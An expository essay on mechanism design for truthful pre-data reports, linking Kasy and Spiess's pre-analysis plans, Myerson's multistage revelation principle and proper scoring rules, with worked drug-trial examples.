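# Truthful reports before the data: Myerson's multistage mechanisms and proper scoring rules

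## An analyst, a decision-maker and a report sent before the data

A pharmaceutical company that wants to sell a new drug runs a clinical trial, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve the drug. The company usually knows a good deal about the drug before the trial starts, and the regulator could make a better decision if she knew it too. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026), the regulator wants effective treatments to reach patients and ineffective ones to stay off the market, but the company wants the widest and quickest authorisation it can get. If the regulator simply asks how promising the drug is, the company has a reason to exaggerate.

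Authors and journal editors are in much the same position. An author wants to publish, while an editor wants to publish only studies of effects large enough to be interesting, and the author often knows better which effects those are. In *Optimal Pre-analysis Plans*, the economists Kasy and Spiess (2024) treat both cases with a single model based on mechanism design, the branch of game theory that asks which rules lead self-interested people to behave in a desired way. Here the desired behaviour is an honest report, sent before anyone has seen the data.

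### What the analyst knows

The analyst is the person who has private information, sends a report and later sees the data. The decision-maker commits to a rule in advance and acts on what the analyst reports. The company and the author are analysts; the regulator and the editor are decision-makers. (Economists usually say "agent" and "principal".)

The signal, written π, is what the analyst privately knows before the data arrive. It may concern the parameter θ, the unknown quantity under study, which could be the size of a drug's effect or the share of patients it helps. It may also concern practical matters, such as which experimental sites will deliver any data. The analyst's prior is the set of probabilities the analyst assigns to the possible values of θ, given the signal and before seeing the data. Kasy and Spiess assume that the analyst and the decision-maker start from the same beliefs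 and that only the analyst then receives the signal, so any conflict between them comes from their interests.

Knowing this prior would help a decision-maker. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, consider a regulator dealing with many companies, some with promising drugs and some with poor ones. If she could see each company's prior, she would set a lenient test for the promising drugs and a strict one for the rest. She would then approve more drugs that work than she could with a single test for every company, with the same proportion of mistaken approvals. But she cannot see the priors, and Shi and colleagues point out that the companies might not answer truthfully if she asked.

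A prior is about θ, which nobody observes directly. The regulator's decision depends on the data, so the analyst also needs probabilities for the data. These form the predictive distribution, written P_π, and they come from averaging over the prior. Suppose the regulator tests the drug on one randomly chosen patient, and θ is the share of patients it helps. A company that thinks θ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8 expects a success with probability

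0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

A company that is certain θ is 0.5 also expects a success with probability 0.5, although its prior is different. *Elicitability (2025)* uses a similar example to show that a single trial can elicit only the believed probability of success.

The analyst in these models maximises expected utility. They attach a value to each possible decision, weight the values using their own probabilities, and choose the action with the highest weighted average. Kasy and Spiess assume that the analyst always prefers a higher decision, whatever the truth about θ. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that the company maximises its predicted probability of approval. The assumption suits the company better than the author, because it leaves out scientists who would rather not publish a false result.

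A decision rule is incentive compatible if no analyst expects to gain from a false report. The analyst has to choose a report before the data arrive and can judge it only by the probabilities they hold at that moment, so an honest report may still turn out badly.

### The order of moves

The interaction that Kasy and Spiess model runs as follows.

1. The decision-maker commits to a decision rule, a function that turns the analyst's report and the disclosed data into a decision.
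2. The analyst receives the signal.
3. The analyst sends a message to the decision-maker.
4. The data arrive, and the analyst sees whichever statistics are available.
5. The analyst discloses all of these statistics or only some of them.
6. The decision-maker applies the rule to the message and the disclosed statistics.

The decision-maker commits first because the analyst has to know what a report will lead to. Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, relate their version of the problem to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds as well as they can. Here, though, the second player has hidden information that affects the first player's payoff.

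At the disclosure step the analyst can withhold results but cannot forge them. The decision-maker does not know which statistics the analyst obtained, so cannot tell whether the analyst hid a missing result or never had it. In one of Kasy and Spiess's examples, the data consist of up to ten estimates of the same effect, and a naive reader applies a standard 5 percent test to whichever estimates the analyst shows. When the true effect is zero, this reader finds an effect close to half the time.

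The message in step 3 is a pre-data message. The best-known form of such a message is the pre-analysis plan, in which researchers state how they will analyse their data before they have seen any. Such plans became a standard requirement for clinical studies from the 1990s and for experiments in economics more recently, as Kasy and Spiess recount in slides on the same work. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) tells companies to set out the main features of the analysis in a protocol before the trial begins, and to finalise the detailed statistical plan before "breaking the blind", which means finding out which patients received which treatment.

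More recently, the FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) recommends that companies whose analysis combines a prior with the trial data specify and justify that prior in the protocol. The agency also wants them to show that they did not build the prior by picking the most favourable earlier studies. These safeguards rely on documents the agency can check. They help less with company knowledge that leaves no record, and there the regulator has to rely on incentives.

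Pre-analysis plans are usually defended as a way to constrain researchers. Critics reply that the plans are burdensome and can prevent valid discoveries. Kasy and Spiess give a more specific reason for having analysts report before seeing the data, which applies when the analyst has private information and also wants something different from what the decision-maker wants. Someone who analyses data for their own decision doesn't need to send themselves a message beforehand, since they have no reason to cheat themselves. Two people with the same goals don't need one either, because the analyst could send the message after seeing the data and the decision-maker could still reach her best decision.

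### Size and power

In many applications the decision is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is typically that the drug has no effect, and rejecting it means concluding that there is one. A test's size is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and its power is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. The FDA's 1998 guidance gives 5 percent as the conventional limit on size and 10 to 20 percent as the conventional chance of missing a real effect, which corresponds to power of 80 to 90 percent.

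Power depends on how large the real effect is, which nobody knows in advance. An analyst with a prior can average power over the possible effects, including no effect, to get a single probability of rejection, which Kasy and Spiess call expected power. The FDA's 2026 draft uses "Bayesian power" for the chance of meeting a trial's success criterion, averaged over a prior. An analyst who only wants the test to reject will maximise expected power. The decision-maker in Kasy and Spiess's model also wants high expected power, but only among tests whose size stays within the limit.

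### A trial with three outcomes

In a small example, a trial ends in one of three outcomes, Low, Middle or High. If the drug has no effect, their probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The regulator requires a test of size at most 0.05. The analyst gives the drug a 0.8 chance of working, and thinks a working drug would produce the outcomes with the probabilities in the third column below. The last column is the predictive distribution. Its Middle entry is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.6125 = 0.5.

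| Outcome | Probability if the drug has no effect | Probability if the drug works | Analyst's predictive probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 0.6125 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.05 | 0.3625 | 0.3 |

The regulator always learns that the trial took place, and she never rejects the null hypothesis if the company withholds the outcome. The company therefore gains nothing by withholding it, so the analysis only needs to consider the message.

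A test assigns each outcome a probability of rejection. Call these probabilities a for Low, b for Middle and c for High. The limit on size requires 0.90a + 0.05b + 0.05c ≤ 0.05, or, after dividing by 0.05,

18a + b + c ≤ 1.

The set of tests that this inequality allows has four corners. One test never rejects, one rejects on Middle, one rejects on High, and one rejects on Low with probability 1/18. Every other permitted test is a lottery over these four, with weight b on the Middle test, c on the High test, 18a on the Low test and the rest on never rejecting. A lottery's expected value cannot exceed that of the best test in it, so one of the four is always optimal for the analyst.

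| Corner test | Size | Expected power for the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Never reject | 0 | 0 |
| Reject on Middle | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Reject on High | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Reject on Low with probability 1/18 | 0.05 | 0.011 |

This analyst picks the Middle test and expects to reject with probability 0.5. Kasy and Spiess prove more generally that an analyst who knows which data will be available can do no better than a likelihood-ratio test, which rejects where the data are most probable under the analyst's belief relative to the null hypothesis. The ratios here are 0.2/0.90, or about 0.22, for Low, 10 for Middle and 6 for High. The Low test looks odd because it rejects on the outcome that an ineffective drug would most often produce. An analyst would choose it only if they thought Low even more likely than the null hypothesis implies. An analyst with the belief (0.96, 0.02, 0.02), for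 example, expects to reject with probability about 0.053 under the Low test, compared with 0.02 under the Middle or High test.

If the company could name its test after seeing the outcome, it would choose the Middle test after Middle, the High test after High and the Low test after Low. With an ineffective drug, the probability of rejection would then be 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.90 × 1/18 = 0.15, three times the permitted size, even though each test is valid on its own.

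Even if the regulator asks for a report before the data, her rule can reward a false answer. Suppose she lets any company that reports at least a 0.8 chance of success reject on both Middle and High, and gives everyone else the Middle test. A company with a poor drug and the belief (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) expects to reject with probability 0.1 if it is honest and 0.2 if it claims a chance of success of at least 0.8. So it makes that claim, as would every company that gives High a positive probability. The regulator learns nothing from the reports, and the size of her test doubles to 0.10.

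She does better if she asks the company for its predictive distribution and promises to apply whichever of the four corner tests is best for the distribution it reports. The analyst with the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) then gets the Middle test by telling the truth. A false report that made High look most likely would lead to the High test, which would reject with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5. No analyst, whatever their belief, can do better with a false report than with the truth.

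A weather forecaster can face the same kind of choice. Suppose she states a probability of rain, and the next day her employer pays her by a formula based on her forecast and whether it rained. Statisticians call the formula a proper scoring rule if she can never expect to earn more by stating a probability other than the one she believes. The analyst also reports a belief about something that has yet to happen, and a rule fixed in advance uses the report and the outcome to determine the analyst's reward, which is the decision itself rather than money.

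Kasy and Spiess argue that the condition that keeps their analyst honest is equivalent to the definition of a proper scoring rule. This would make getting an honest report from an interested party before the data arrive the same problem as scoring a forecast. Shi and colleagues find a closely related connection for menus in which each test has its own fee and reward.

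## Myerson's revelation principle when information arrives in stages

A regulator has endless ways to ask a company what it knows. She can offer it a list of tests, hold an interview, or send one questionnaire before the trial and another after it. She could never try them all to find the best. The revelation principle lets her consider only direct mechanisms, in which she asks each participant for their private information, because a direct mechanism with honest reports can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves.

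### One analyst and one report

Suppose a mechanism lets the analyst send any message m from a list and assigns a decision rule g(m) to each message. Let U(g(m), π) be the utility that an analyst with signal π expects from that rule, and let m\*(π) be the message that maximizes this utility.

The matching direct mechanism asks for the signal. If the analyst reports π′, it applies the rule d(π′) = g(m\*(π′)), which is the rule an analyst with signal π′ would have obtained before. For any true signal π and any reported signal π′,

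U(d(π), π) = U(g(m\*(π)), π) ≥ U(g(m\*(π′)), π) = U(d(π′), π).

The inequality holds because m\*(π) is at least as good for this analyst as any other message, including the one an analyst with signal π′ would send. An honest report is therefore optimal and leads to the same decision rule as the original mechanism. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the same proof for several participants, each of whom averages over what the others might know. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains that in equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself".

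The direct mechanism that the principle constructs keeps the faults of the original. In the three-outcome trial, one of the regulator's rules let any company that claimed at least a 0.8 chance of success reject on both Middle and High, and nearly every company made the claim. In the matching direct mechanism, the company reports its belief and the regulator applies the Middle-and-High test whatever the report. Companies no longer have a reason to lie, but the test's size is still 0.10, and the regulator has to ignore their honest reports.

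### Several participants

The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* credits Allan Gibbard with the first version of the principle, in 1973. Several economists, including Roger Myerson, then independently extended it to people who have different information and reason about each other with probabilities. In 1982 Myerson added hidden actions. In this version, a mediator collects private reports and sends each person a private recommendation, so participants must report honestly and obey their recommendations.

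An example in Myerson's lecture shows how much the timing of a report can matter. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at $100 or $20. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two values equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and then applies this plan:

| Reported values | Chance of a trade | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Seller $0, buyer $100 | 1 | $50 |
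| Seller $0, buyer $20 | 5/6 | $20 |
| Seller $80, buyer $100 | 5/6 | $80 |
| Seller $80, buyer $20 | 0 | none |

A seller whose true value is $0 expects 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (5/6) × 20 = $33.33 from reporting honestly. Claiming a value of $80 also yields an expected 0.5 × (5/6) × 80 = $33.33, so the seller has no reason to lie. But if the seller learns before reporting that the buyer has reported $100, honesty is worth $50 and the lie is worth (5/6) × 80 = $66.67, so the plan no longer keeps the seller honest.

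A seller who reports before learning which case has come up compares average payoffs, so a loss in one case can offset a gain in another. Once the seller knows the case, honesty has to be at least as good for the seller as lying in each case separately. This is also a reason to ask an analyst for a report before the data arrive.

### Myerson's model with several stages

Myerson's 1986 paper extended the principle to interactions in which people learn and act more than once. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) sets out a version in which each period has four steps.

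1. Each player receives a private signal, whose probabilities can depend on all earlier signals and actions.
2. Each player sends a private report to the mediator.
3. The mediator sends each player a private message.
4. Each player takes an action.

The base game consists of the signals, actions and payoffs. The designer can change only the communication system, which consists of the possible reports and messages. Under direct communication, a player reports their latest signal and the action they took in the previous period, and the mediator's message is a recommended action. A player is honest if they report truthfully, and obedient if they take the recommended action.

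The mediator has to speak at every stage, because recommending a complete plan to each player at the start can miss outcomes that later messages make possible. Makris and Renou (2021) show this in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, using a model close to Myerson's. In their example, Player 1 moves and then Player 2 moves, at first without knowing what Player 1 did. If the mediator makes recommendations only at the start, each player gets a payoff of 1. If the mediator can wait and base the message to Player 2 on whether Player 1 obeyed, Player 1 can get 2.5 while Player 2 still gets 1.

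Françoise Forges showed in 1986 that the revelation principle holds in these games for Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy while the others keep theirs. To explain the result, Sugaya and Wolitzky start with an equilibrium in any communication system and give each player an imaginary assistant, called a "personal mediator". The assistant hears everything the player learns and does, exchanges messages with the central mediator on the player's behalf, and advises the player on what to do. The player controls the assistant's strategy and so has nothing to gain by deceiving it.

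If we now merge all the assistants with the central mediator and fix their strategies at the equilibrium ones, we get a direct mechanism. Each player can still lie to the assistant or ignore its advice, but can no longer tell it to send other messages. The players therefore have fewer ways to deviate, and since no original deviation benefited the player who made it, honesty and obedience remain optimal.

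### What happens after a surprise

When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can rely on a threat that a player would never want to carry out, as long as nobody tests it. Economists therefore usually use a stricter concept, such as sequential equilibrium. It requires every player's behaviour to be optimal at every point, even after events that should never happen in equilibrium, which the players explain as the result of very rare mistakes.

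Myerson's own solution was the sequential communication equilibrium, which consists of a plan for the mediator, limits on the messages the mediator may send, and a system of beliefs that covers even events with probability zero. A player who has never lied to the mediator must find it optimal to be honest and obedient at every point, whatever has happened so far.

Myerson also introduced codominated actions, which give a simpler way to identify the outcomes of sequential communication equilibria. An action is codominated if a player who expects nobody to take a codominated action later would have no reason to take it under any belief consistent with what the player knows. Myerson proved that an outcome can arise in a sequential communication equilibrium exactly when it can arise in a Nash equilibrium where players are honest and obedient and never take codominated actions. To find all these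 outcomes, one deletes the codominated actions from the game and solves a finite set of linear inequalities.

Researchers often cited the 1986 paper and then considered only direct mechanisms, without quite claiming that this was harmless. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this restriction isn't always harmless for sequential equilibrium. In their counterexample, Player 1 chooses A, B or C and then privately sees a coin toss. The mediator, who has not seen the choice, picks A or B. Player 1 gains 1 if the two choices differ, but choosing C lowers Player 1's payoff by a further 3, so it is never worthwhile. Player 2 learns only whether the choices differ, and can then punish Player 1 by lowering Player 1's payoff by 1. Punishing also lowers Player 2's own payoff, unless Player 1 chose C and the coin came up heads.

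The mediator wants to name A or B at random, have Player 1 obey, and then pick the same letter. Only the threat of punishment keeps Player 1 from choosing the other letter, and Player 2 will carry out the threat only if convinced that Player 1 chose C and saw heads. If communication is direct and the players are honest and obedient, nothing can convince Player 2 of that. The mediator can't recommend C, because Player 1 would not obey. If Player 1 chose C by mistake, they would report whatever made punishment least likely, so the mediator could not tell heads from tails.

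One extra message solves the problem. With a tiny probability, the mediator gives Player 1 a "free pass", a promise that the mediator will almost certainly ignore Player 1's later reports. A player with a free pass has no reason to lie. When the mediator tells Player 2 to punish, Player 2 can suppose that Player 1 had a free pass, chose C by mistake and truthfully reported heads. The mediator never gives the free pass in equilibrium. In this small game, a direct mechanism could use the recommendation "C" instead of the free pass, but Player 1 would then have to disobey that recommendation. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the example to a game in which no direct mechanism works, even one that lets players lie or disobey.

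Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that Myerson's calculation still finds every outcome that a sequential equilibrium can produce, although some of these outcomes require the extra message.

### Why the analyst's case is simpler

The counterexample depends on what one player believes about another player's mistakes. With a single player there are no such beliefs, and Sugaya and Wolitzky show that the revelation principle then holds for sequential equilibrium too. A lone player can reach a situation that the equilibrium rules out only by departing from their own strategy. We can replace what the strategy prescribes there with the best available behaviour without changing anyone else's incentives.

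Once the decision-maker has committed to a decision rule, she has no choices left, and her rule responds to the message and the disclosed data much as a mediator would. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, the mediator can follow any strategy because it does not care about the outcome. The decision-maker does care, but her commitment binds her to the rule anyway. Without that commitment, she would be a second player. She might make the test stricter after an honest but pessimistic report, and a company that expected this would not send one.

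For a single analyst who reports both before and after the data, the earlier proof needs little change. Suppose that in some mechanism the best plan for an analyst with signal π is to send m₁\*(π) before the data and m₂\*(π, x) after seeing data x. In the direct mechanism, the analyst reports a signal π′ and later data x′, and the mechanism feeds m₁\*(π′) and m₂\*(π′, x′) into the original mechanism. Honest reports reproduce the best plan, and lies produce only messages the analyst could have sent in the original mechanism, so no combination of lies does better than honesty. The argument also works when the analyst can withhold data but not forge them, since an analyst who pretends to have less data can disclose whatever someone with less data could.

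Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorems cover games with finitely many signals, actions and messages. An analyst may hold any of infinitely many beliefs, but the argument for one person requires only that each analyst has a best plan.

A mechanism in which the analyst reports only after the data arrive is a special case of a mechanism with reports before and after the data, where the early report has no effect. Adding an early report therefore can't reduce what the decision-maker can achieve, and Kasy and Spiess show that it lets her implement more decision rules.

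### When to report: a pilot study

In the earlier trial with outcomes Low, Middle and High, suppose the company is about to run a small pilot study. The pilot will move the company's belief to either (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), with equal chance. Its belief today is the average of the two, (0.25, 0.35, 0.40). The regulator allows the same tests as before, each of size at most 0.05. The table shows the company's expected power.

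| Test | Today | Pilot leads to (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | Pilot leads to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject on Middle | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Reject on High | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reject on Low with probability 1/18 | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.017 |

A company that has to choose today picks the High test and expects power of 0.40. Waiting for the pilot raises expected power to 0.50, because the company can then pick the Middle test in one case and the High test in the other. Waiting can never lower the expected power of the best test, because the company could always ignore the pilot result (the best power is a convex function of the belief).

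Waiting for the pilot's result does not raise the size of the test either, provided the pilot is independent of the main trial. If the drug has no effect, the pilot's result does not help predict the main trial's, so whichever test the company picks will reject with probability 0.05. If the company reports after seeing the main data, it can fit the test to the outcome, and the size rises to 0.15. The best time for the report in this example is therefore after the pilot and before the main data.

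### Two lies that work together

If the regulator asks for reports both before and after the pilot, checking each one on its own isn't enough. Suppose the drug is type A or type B, and the pilot comes out positive or negative. For type A, a positive result leads to the belief (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and a negative one to (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). For type B, the two beliefs are swapped. Only the company knows the drug's type and sees the pilot result.

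The regulator asks for the type now and the pilot's result later. She then applies whichever test, Middle or High, suits the reported belief. But she is wary of type A drugs, so for them she rejects the null hypothesis only 80 percent of the time when the test says she should. A company with a type A drug has four options:

| Type reported | Pilot result reported | Power if positive | Power if negative | Average |
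|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | True | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A (true) | Reversed | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| B (false) | True | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B (false) | Reversed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Either lie alone lowers the company's power, but the two together raise it from 0.40 to 0.50, because the company escapes the penalty on type A and then reverses the pilot's result to get the right test. To catch this, the regulator has to compare honesty with an early lie followed by whatever is best for the company from then on, not just with an early lie followed by honest behaviour. Dropping the penalty is enough to restore honesty here, since each type then expects power of 0.50 from telling the truth and can't get more.

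Sugaya and Wolitzky follow Myerson in checking such combinations directly. They contrast this with Robert Townsend's 1988 approach, in which players report their whole history again in every period. A player who lied earlier can then confess, and the designer can check one lie at a time. Sugaya and Wolitzky's results imply that these repeated reports don't enlarge the set of possible outcomes.

Sellers face the same problem when customers learn their plans gradually. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000) studies buyers who know only the probabilities of their possible valuations when they sign a contract, and learn the actual valuation later. A ticket seller, for example, can offer a menu of refund contracts. The seller then learns something about those probabilities from the contract a buyer chooses, and something about the valuation from whether the buyer later uses the ticket or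 returns it.

Suppose an airline has one holidaymaker who values a seat at $600 for certain and one business traveller who values it at either $1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. It offers a non-refundable ticket for $590 and a fully refundable one for $980. The business traveller buys the refundable ticket, which gives them an expected gain of 0.5 × $20 = $10, whereas the non-refundable one would give them an expected loss of $90. The holidaymaker gains $10 from the non-refundable ticket. To check whether they would do better by posing as a business traveller, the airline has to consider what they would do after buying the refundable ticket. They would return it for a refund and gain nothing, so they buy the non-refundable one.

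If seats cost the airline nothing, this menu earns it 590 + 0.5 × 980 = $1,080 on average. If it waited until both travellers knew their plans and charged a single price, it could expect at most $900. Courty and Li find that the best contracts depend on how much buyers initially know about their valuations, not on uncertainty that affects all buyers alike.

### Asking people what they expect to learn

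The company with an upcoming pilot holds the belief (0.25, 0.35, 0.40) today, and a company with no pilot could hold the same belief. If the regulator asks only for today's probabilities, both give the same answer, although only the first expects to learn something useful.

*Dynamic Belief Elicitation* (Chambers and Lambert 2018, published in *Econometrica* in 2021) shows how to tell such people apart. Its main example is a student about to take a pass-fail test. The student gives some probability to passing before the test, and may revise it after taking the test but before seeing the grade. An experimenter wants to know both probabilities and what the student expected in advance to learn from taking the test.

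Choices between menus reveal how much someone expects to learn. Suppose two students each start with a 0.5 chance of passing a test. One expects to learn nothing about the result from taking it, and the other expects to know the result for certain. Before the test, the experimenter offers each a choice between $6 for sure and a bet that pays $10 if, after taking the test, they guess correctly whether they passed. The first student expects $5 from the bet and takes the $6, while the second expects $10 and takes the bet.

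A sponsor can use the same kind of offer to tell the two companies apart. Suppose the sponsor pays a company $100 if its test rejects the null hypothesis, and offers it $45 to give up that chance. The company with a pilot expects $50 if it can choose its test afterwards, so it refuses. The company without one expects $40 and accepts.

A single offer gives a yes or a no. To get exact numbers, Chambers and Lambert ask for the belief and then let the experimenter choose on the student's behalf from an offer drawn at random. In the simplest version the student will learn either everything or nothing. Before the test, the student reports a probability p of passing and a probability α of learning everything. After the test, the student reports a new probability q of passing. The experimenter scores q by 1 − (q − x)², where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An honest student who learns everything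 scores 1, and one who learns nothing expects 1 − p(1 − p). Before the test, the student therefore expects a later score of

1 − (1 − α)p(1 − p).

With p = 0.5, this is 0.75 for a student who will learn nothing and 1 for a student who will learn everything. Once the grade is known, the experimenter draws a payment B at random between 0 and 1. She pays B if it exceeds the later score implied by the student's early report, and otherwise pays the later score. A false α would sometimes make her choose the option that is worse for the student, so the student does best to report α honestly. A separate score of the same form gives the student a reason to report p honestly too. She draws B only at the end because a student who knew that q would not count would have no reason to report it carefully.

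The general version allows the student any set of expectations about their later probability of passing, P. The student reports a distribution F for P. The experimenter draws two numbers, A and B, between 0 and 1. She works out φ, the average of the larger of B and P under the reported distribution. This is the value of being able to choose later between B for sure and a payment of 1 for passing. If A is at least φ, she pays A, and otherwise the student makes the later choice. If the true value of that choice is φ and the student's report implies φ′ instead, the student's expected payoff for a given B is

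½ + ½φ² − ½(φ′ − φ)².

The last term is the loss from misreporting. It is zero for every B only if the reported distribution is the true one, so only the truthful report is optimal.

But the expected loss from a false report can be very small. Suppose the event is High instead of a pass. The company with a pilot expects its probability of High to become 0.3 or 0.5, and the company without one expects it to stay at 0.4. The two values of φ differ only when B lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and by at most 0.05. If one company copies the other's report, it loses about 0.00008 on average, which is less than a cent with a prize of $100. An incentive that small may not matter much to someone who finds working out the true answer tiresome.

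Simply combining two ordinary scoring rules doesn't elicit truthful reports. Suppose an experimenter scores a student's forecast m of their own later report q by 1 − (m − q)², and scores the later report against the outcome x by 1 − (q − x)². A student who forecast 0.4 and now believes 0.5 does best to report 0.45, because a small move away from the truth barely lowers the expected score on the later report and raises the forecast score by more. Chambers and Lambert avoid this by letting the early report change how much the later score counts, and they show that some such link between the reports is always necessary. When a second round of private information arrives before the outcome, the obvious extension of their method can fail to separate different expectations, so they need a richer set of choices.

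These protocols assume that people care only about their average payment. For people who dislike risk, Chambers and Lambert suggest rewarding them with chances of winning a fixed prize. For a company that wants only a rejection, the regulator's decision already works like such a prize, since the company cares only about the probability of rejection. But the limit on size prevents the regulator from offering chances of rejection as freely as an experimenter can offer chances of a prize.

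## Which decision rules an analyst will go along with

So far the company in the running example has had a single outcome to disclose, and it could never gain by hiding it. Most studies produce several results, and an analyst who chooses which to show may leave out the bad ones. A decision rule must then give the analyst no reason to send a false message before the data arrive or to hide results afterwards. Kasy and Spiess work out exactly which rules meet both conditions.

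### Statistics that may be missing

The model starts with a list of n statistics, X = (X₁, …, Xₙ). These could be estimates from different experimental sites, results for different groups of patients, or measurements of different outcomes. J is the set of statistics the analyst obtains, and I is the subset of J that the analyst discloses. Their values are written X_J and X_I. If a company plans trials at three sites and the second one falls through, J = {1, 3}, and the company can disclose both results, either one, or neither.

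The signal π can be informative about θ, J, or both. But for a given θ, neither π nor J helps predict the values in X, so a site never drops out because its results were going to be bad. The decision A is a number, and the analyst's utility v(A) always rises with A. In a hypothesis test, A is the probability of rejection.

*Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) uses a rare coin from an archaeological expedition as an example of evidence that people can hide but not forge. Only someone who found the coin can show it, and that person can also choose to keep it hidden.

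For drug trials, it is a reasonable simplification to assume that results can be hidden but not falsified. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, give two examples of hidden or delayed results. Merck held back data linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. They also cite a count of 4,209 trials that were legally required to report results in 2018 and 2019, of which only 41 percent met the one-year deadline. They note that falsification is less common and usually brings harsher penalties.

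Hiding results works only if the decision-maker doesn't know J. If she knew the company had three results, she could demand all three and choose the lowest possible decision if one was missing. Dai and colleagues find something similar in a model where a sender can secretly run extra experiments. If the receiver knows the sender can run at most five, the sender can run five uninformative ones and disclose them all, which proves that nothing is hidden. The possibility of hiding results hurts the sender only if the receiver is unsure how many experiments the sender could have run.

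### The two conditions

The decision-maker announces a rule a(M, X_I, I), which depends on the analyst's message M and the disclosed statistics. The analyst then picks the message and disclosure that serve them best. The resulting decision is a function ā(π, X_J, J) of everything the analyst knew. Kasy and Spiess call ā a reduced-form decision function, and call it implementable if some announced rule leads to it.

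Their Theorem 1 gives two conditions that an implementable ā must meet, and any ā that meets both is implementable.

1. Truthful message. For every true signal π and every other signal π′,

   E[v(ā(π′, X_J, J)) | π] ≤ E[v(ā(π, X_J, J)) | π].

2. Monotonicity. For every signal π, all data X, every available set J and every set I contained in J,

   ā(π, X_I, I) ≤ ā(π, X_J, J).

Both sides of the first inequality use the probabilities of an analyst whose true signal is π. This analyst must not expect to gain from the decisions meant for someone with signal π′. The second condition compares decisions once the data are in, without using probabilities, and requires that showing more results never lowers the decision.

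Many ordinary statistical procedures violate monotonicity. Suppose two sites each produce an estimate with a standard error of 1, and the decision-maker tests for a positive effect at the 5 percent level. If she sees one estimate, she rejects the null hypothesis when that estimate exceeds 1.645. If she sees two, she divides their sum by √2 and uses the same cut-off. An analyst with the estimates 2.0 and 0.1 gets a rejection by showing only the first. Showing both gives 2.1/√2 = 1.48, which is too low, so an analyst who wants a rejection hides the second estimate.

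The conditions in Theorem 1 only have to hold for some function ã that equals ā except in cases with probability zero. Suppose a company with a certain signal is sure to obtain all its results. Then the value of ā for that signal with a missing result doesn't affect what happens, because that case never arises. But the company could still pretend that a result was missing, so the decision-maker has to choose a decision for that case too. The theorem requires only that she can find one that satisfies both conditions.

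### The proof in both directions

Suppose first that both conditions hold. The decision-maker asks for the signal and announces ã itself as her rule. Consider an analyst with signal π who plans to report π′ and perhaps hide some of the results later. By monotonicity, disclosing everything after the report π′ is at least as good as hiding anything. The plan is therefore worth at most

E[v(ã(π′, X_J, J)) | π],

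and by the truthful-message condition, this is no more than the analyst expects from reporting π and disclosing everything. Honesty and full disclosure are therefore optimal, and they lead to ā.

In the pilot-study example, two lies together helped the company, though each alone harmed it. That can't happen here, because monotonicity holds after every message, including a false one. Someone who has lied about the signal still has no reason to hide data, so checking the two conditions separately is enough.

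For the other direction, suppose that some announced rule a leads to ā. The messages in this rule can be anything at all. Let M\*(π) be the message that an analyst with signal π sends, and define

ã(π, X_J, J) = max a(M\*(π), X_I, I), taken over all sets I contained in J.

This is the highest decision an analyst can get after sending M\*(π) and obtaining the statistics in J. The analyst always discloses whatever leads to the highest decision, so ã agrees with ā in every case that can occur.

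The rule ã satisfies both conditions. It is monotone because an analyst with more statistics has more sets to choose from, so the maximum can't fall when J grows. An analyst with signal π could have sent the message M\*(π′) and then disclosed whatever was best, which would have led to ã(π′, X_J, J). The analyst sent M\*(π) instead, so M\*(π) must be at least as good in expectation, as the truthful-message condition requires.

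The second half of the proof assumes that the analyst wants a higher decision whatever the truth about θ. So two analysts who have sent the same message and obtained the same data want to disclose the same things, even if their beliefs differ. If analysts also cared whether their published results were true, their beliefs could affect what they disclosed, and a single maximum would no longer describe their choice.

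For a yes-or-no decision, A is a probability and we can set the analyst's utility equal to A. Both conditions are then linear inequalities, so a lottery between two implementable rules is also implementable. If there are finitely many signals and possible data sets, a decision-maker with a linear objective can find her best rule by linear programming.

### Claims that the decision-maker can partly check

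The proof resembles the argument for the revelation principle, but Kasy and Spiess point out that Myerson's principle does not apply directly to their model. The usual form of the principle requires that any participant can imitate any other. Here a company with results from one site can't imitate a company with results from two, because it would have to produce the second result. Economists call such claims partially verifiable. Green and Laffont characterised the cases in which the revelation principle still holds in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986).

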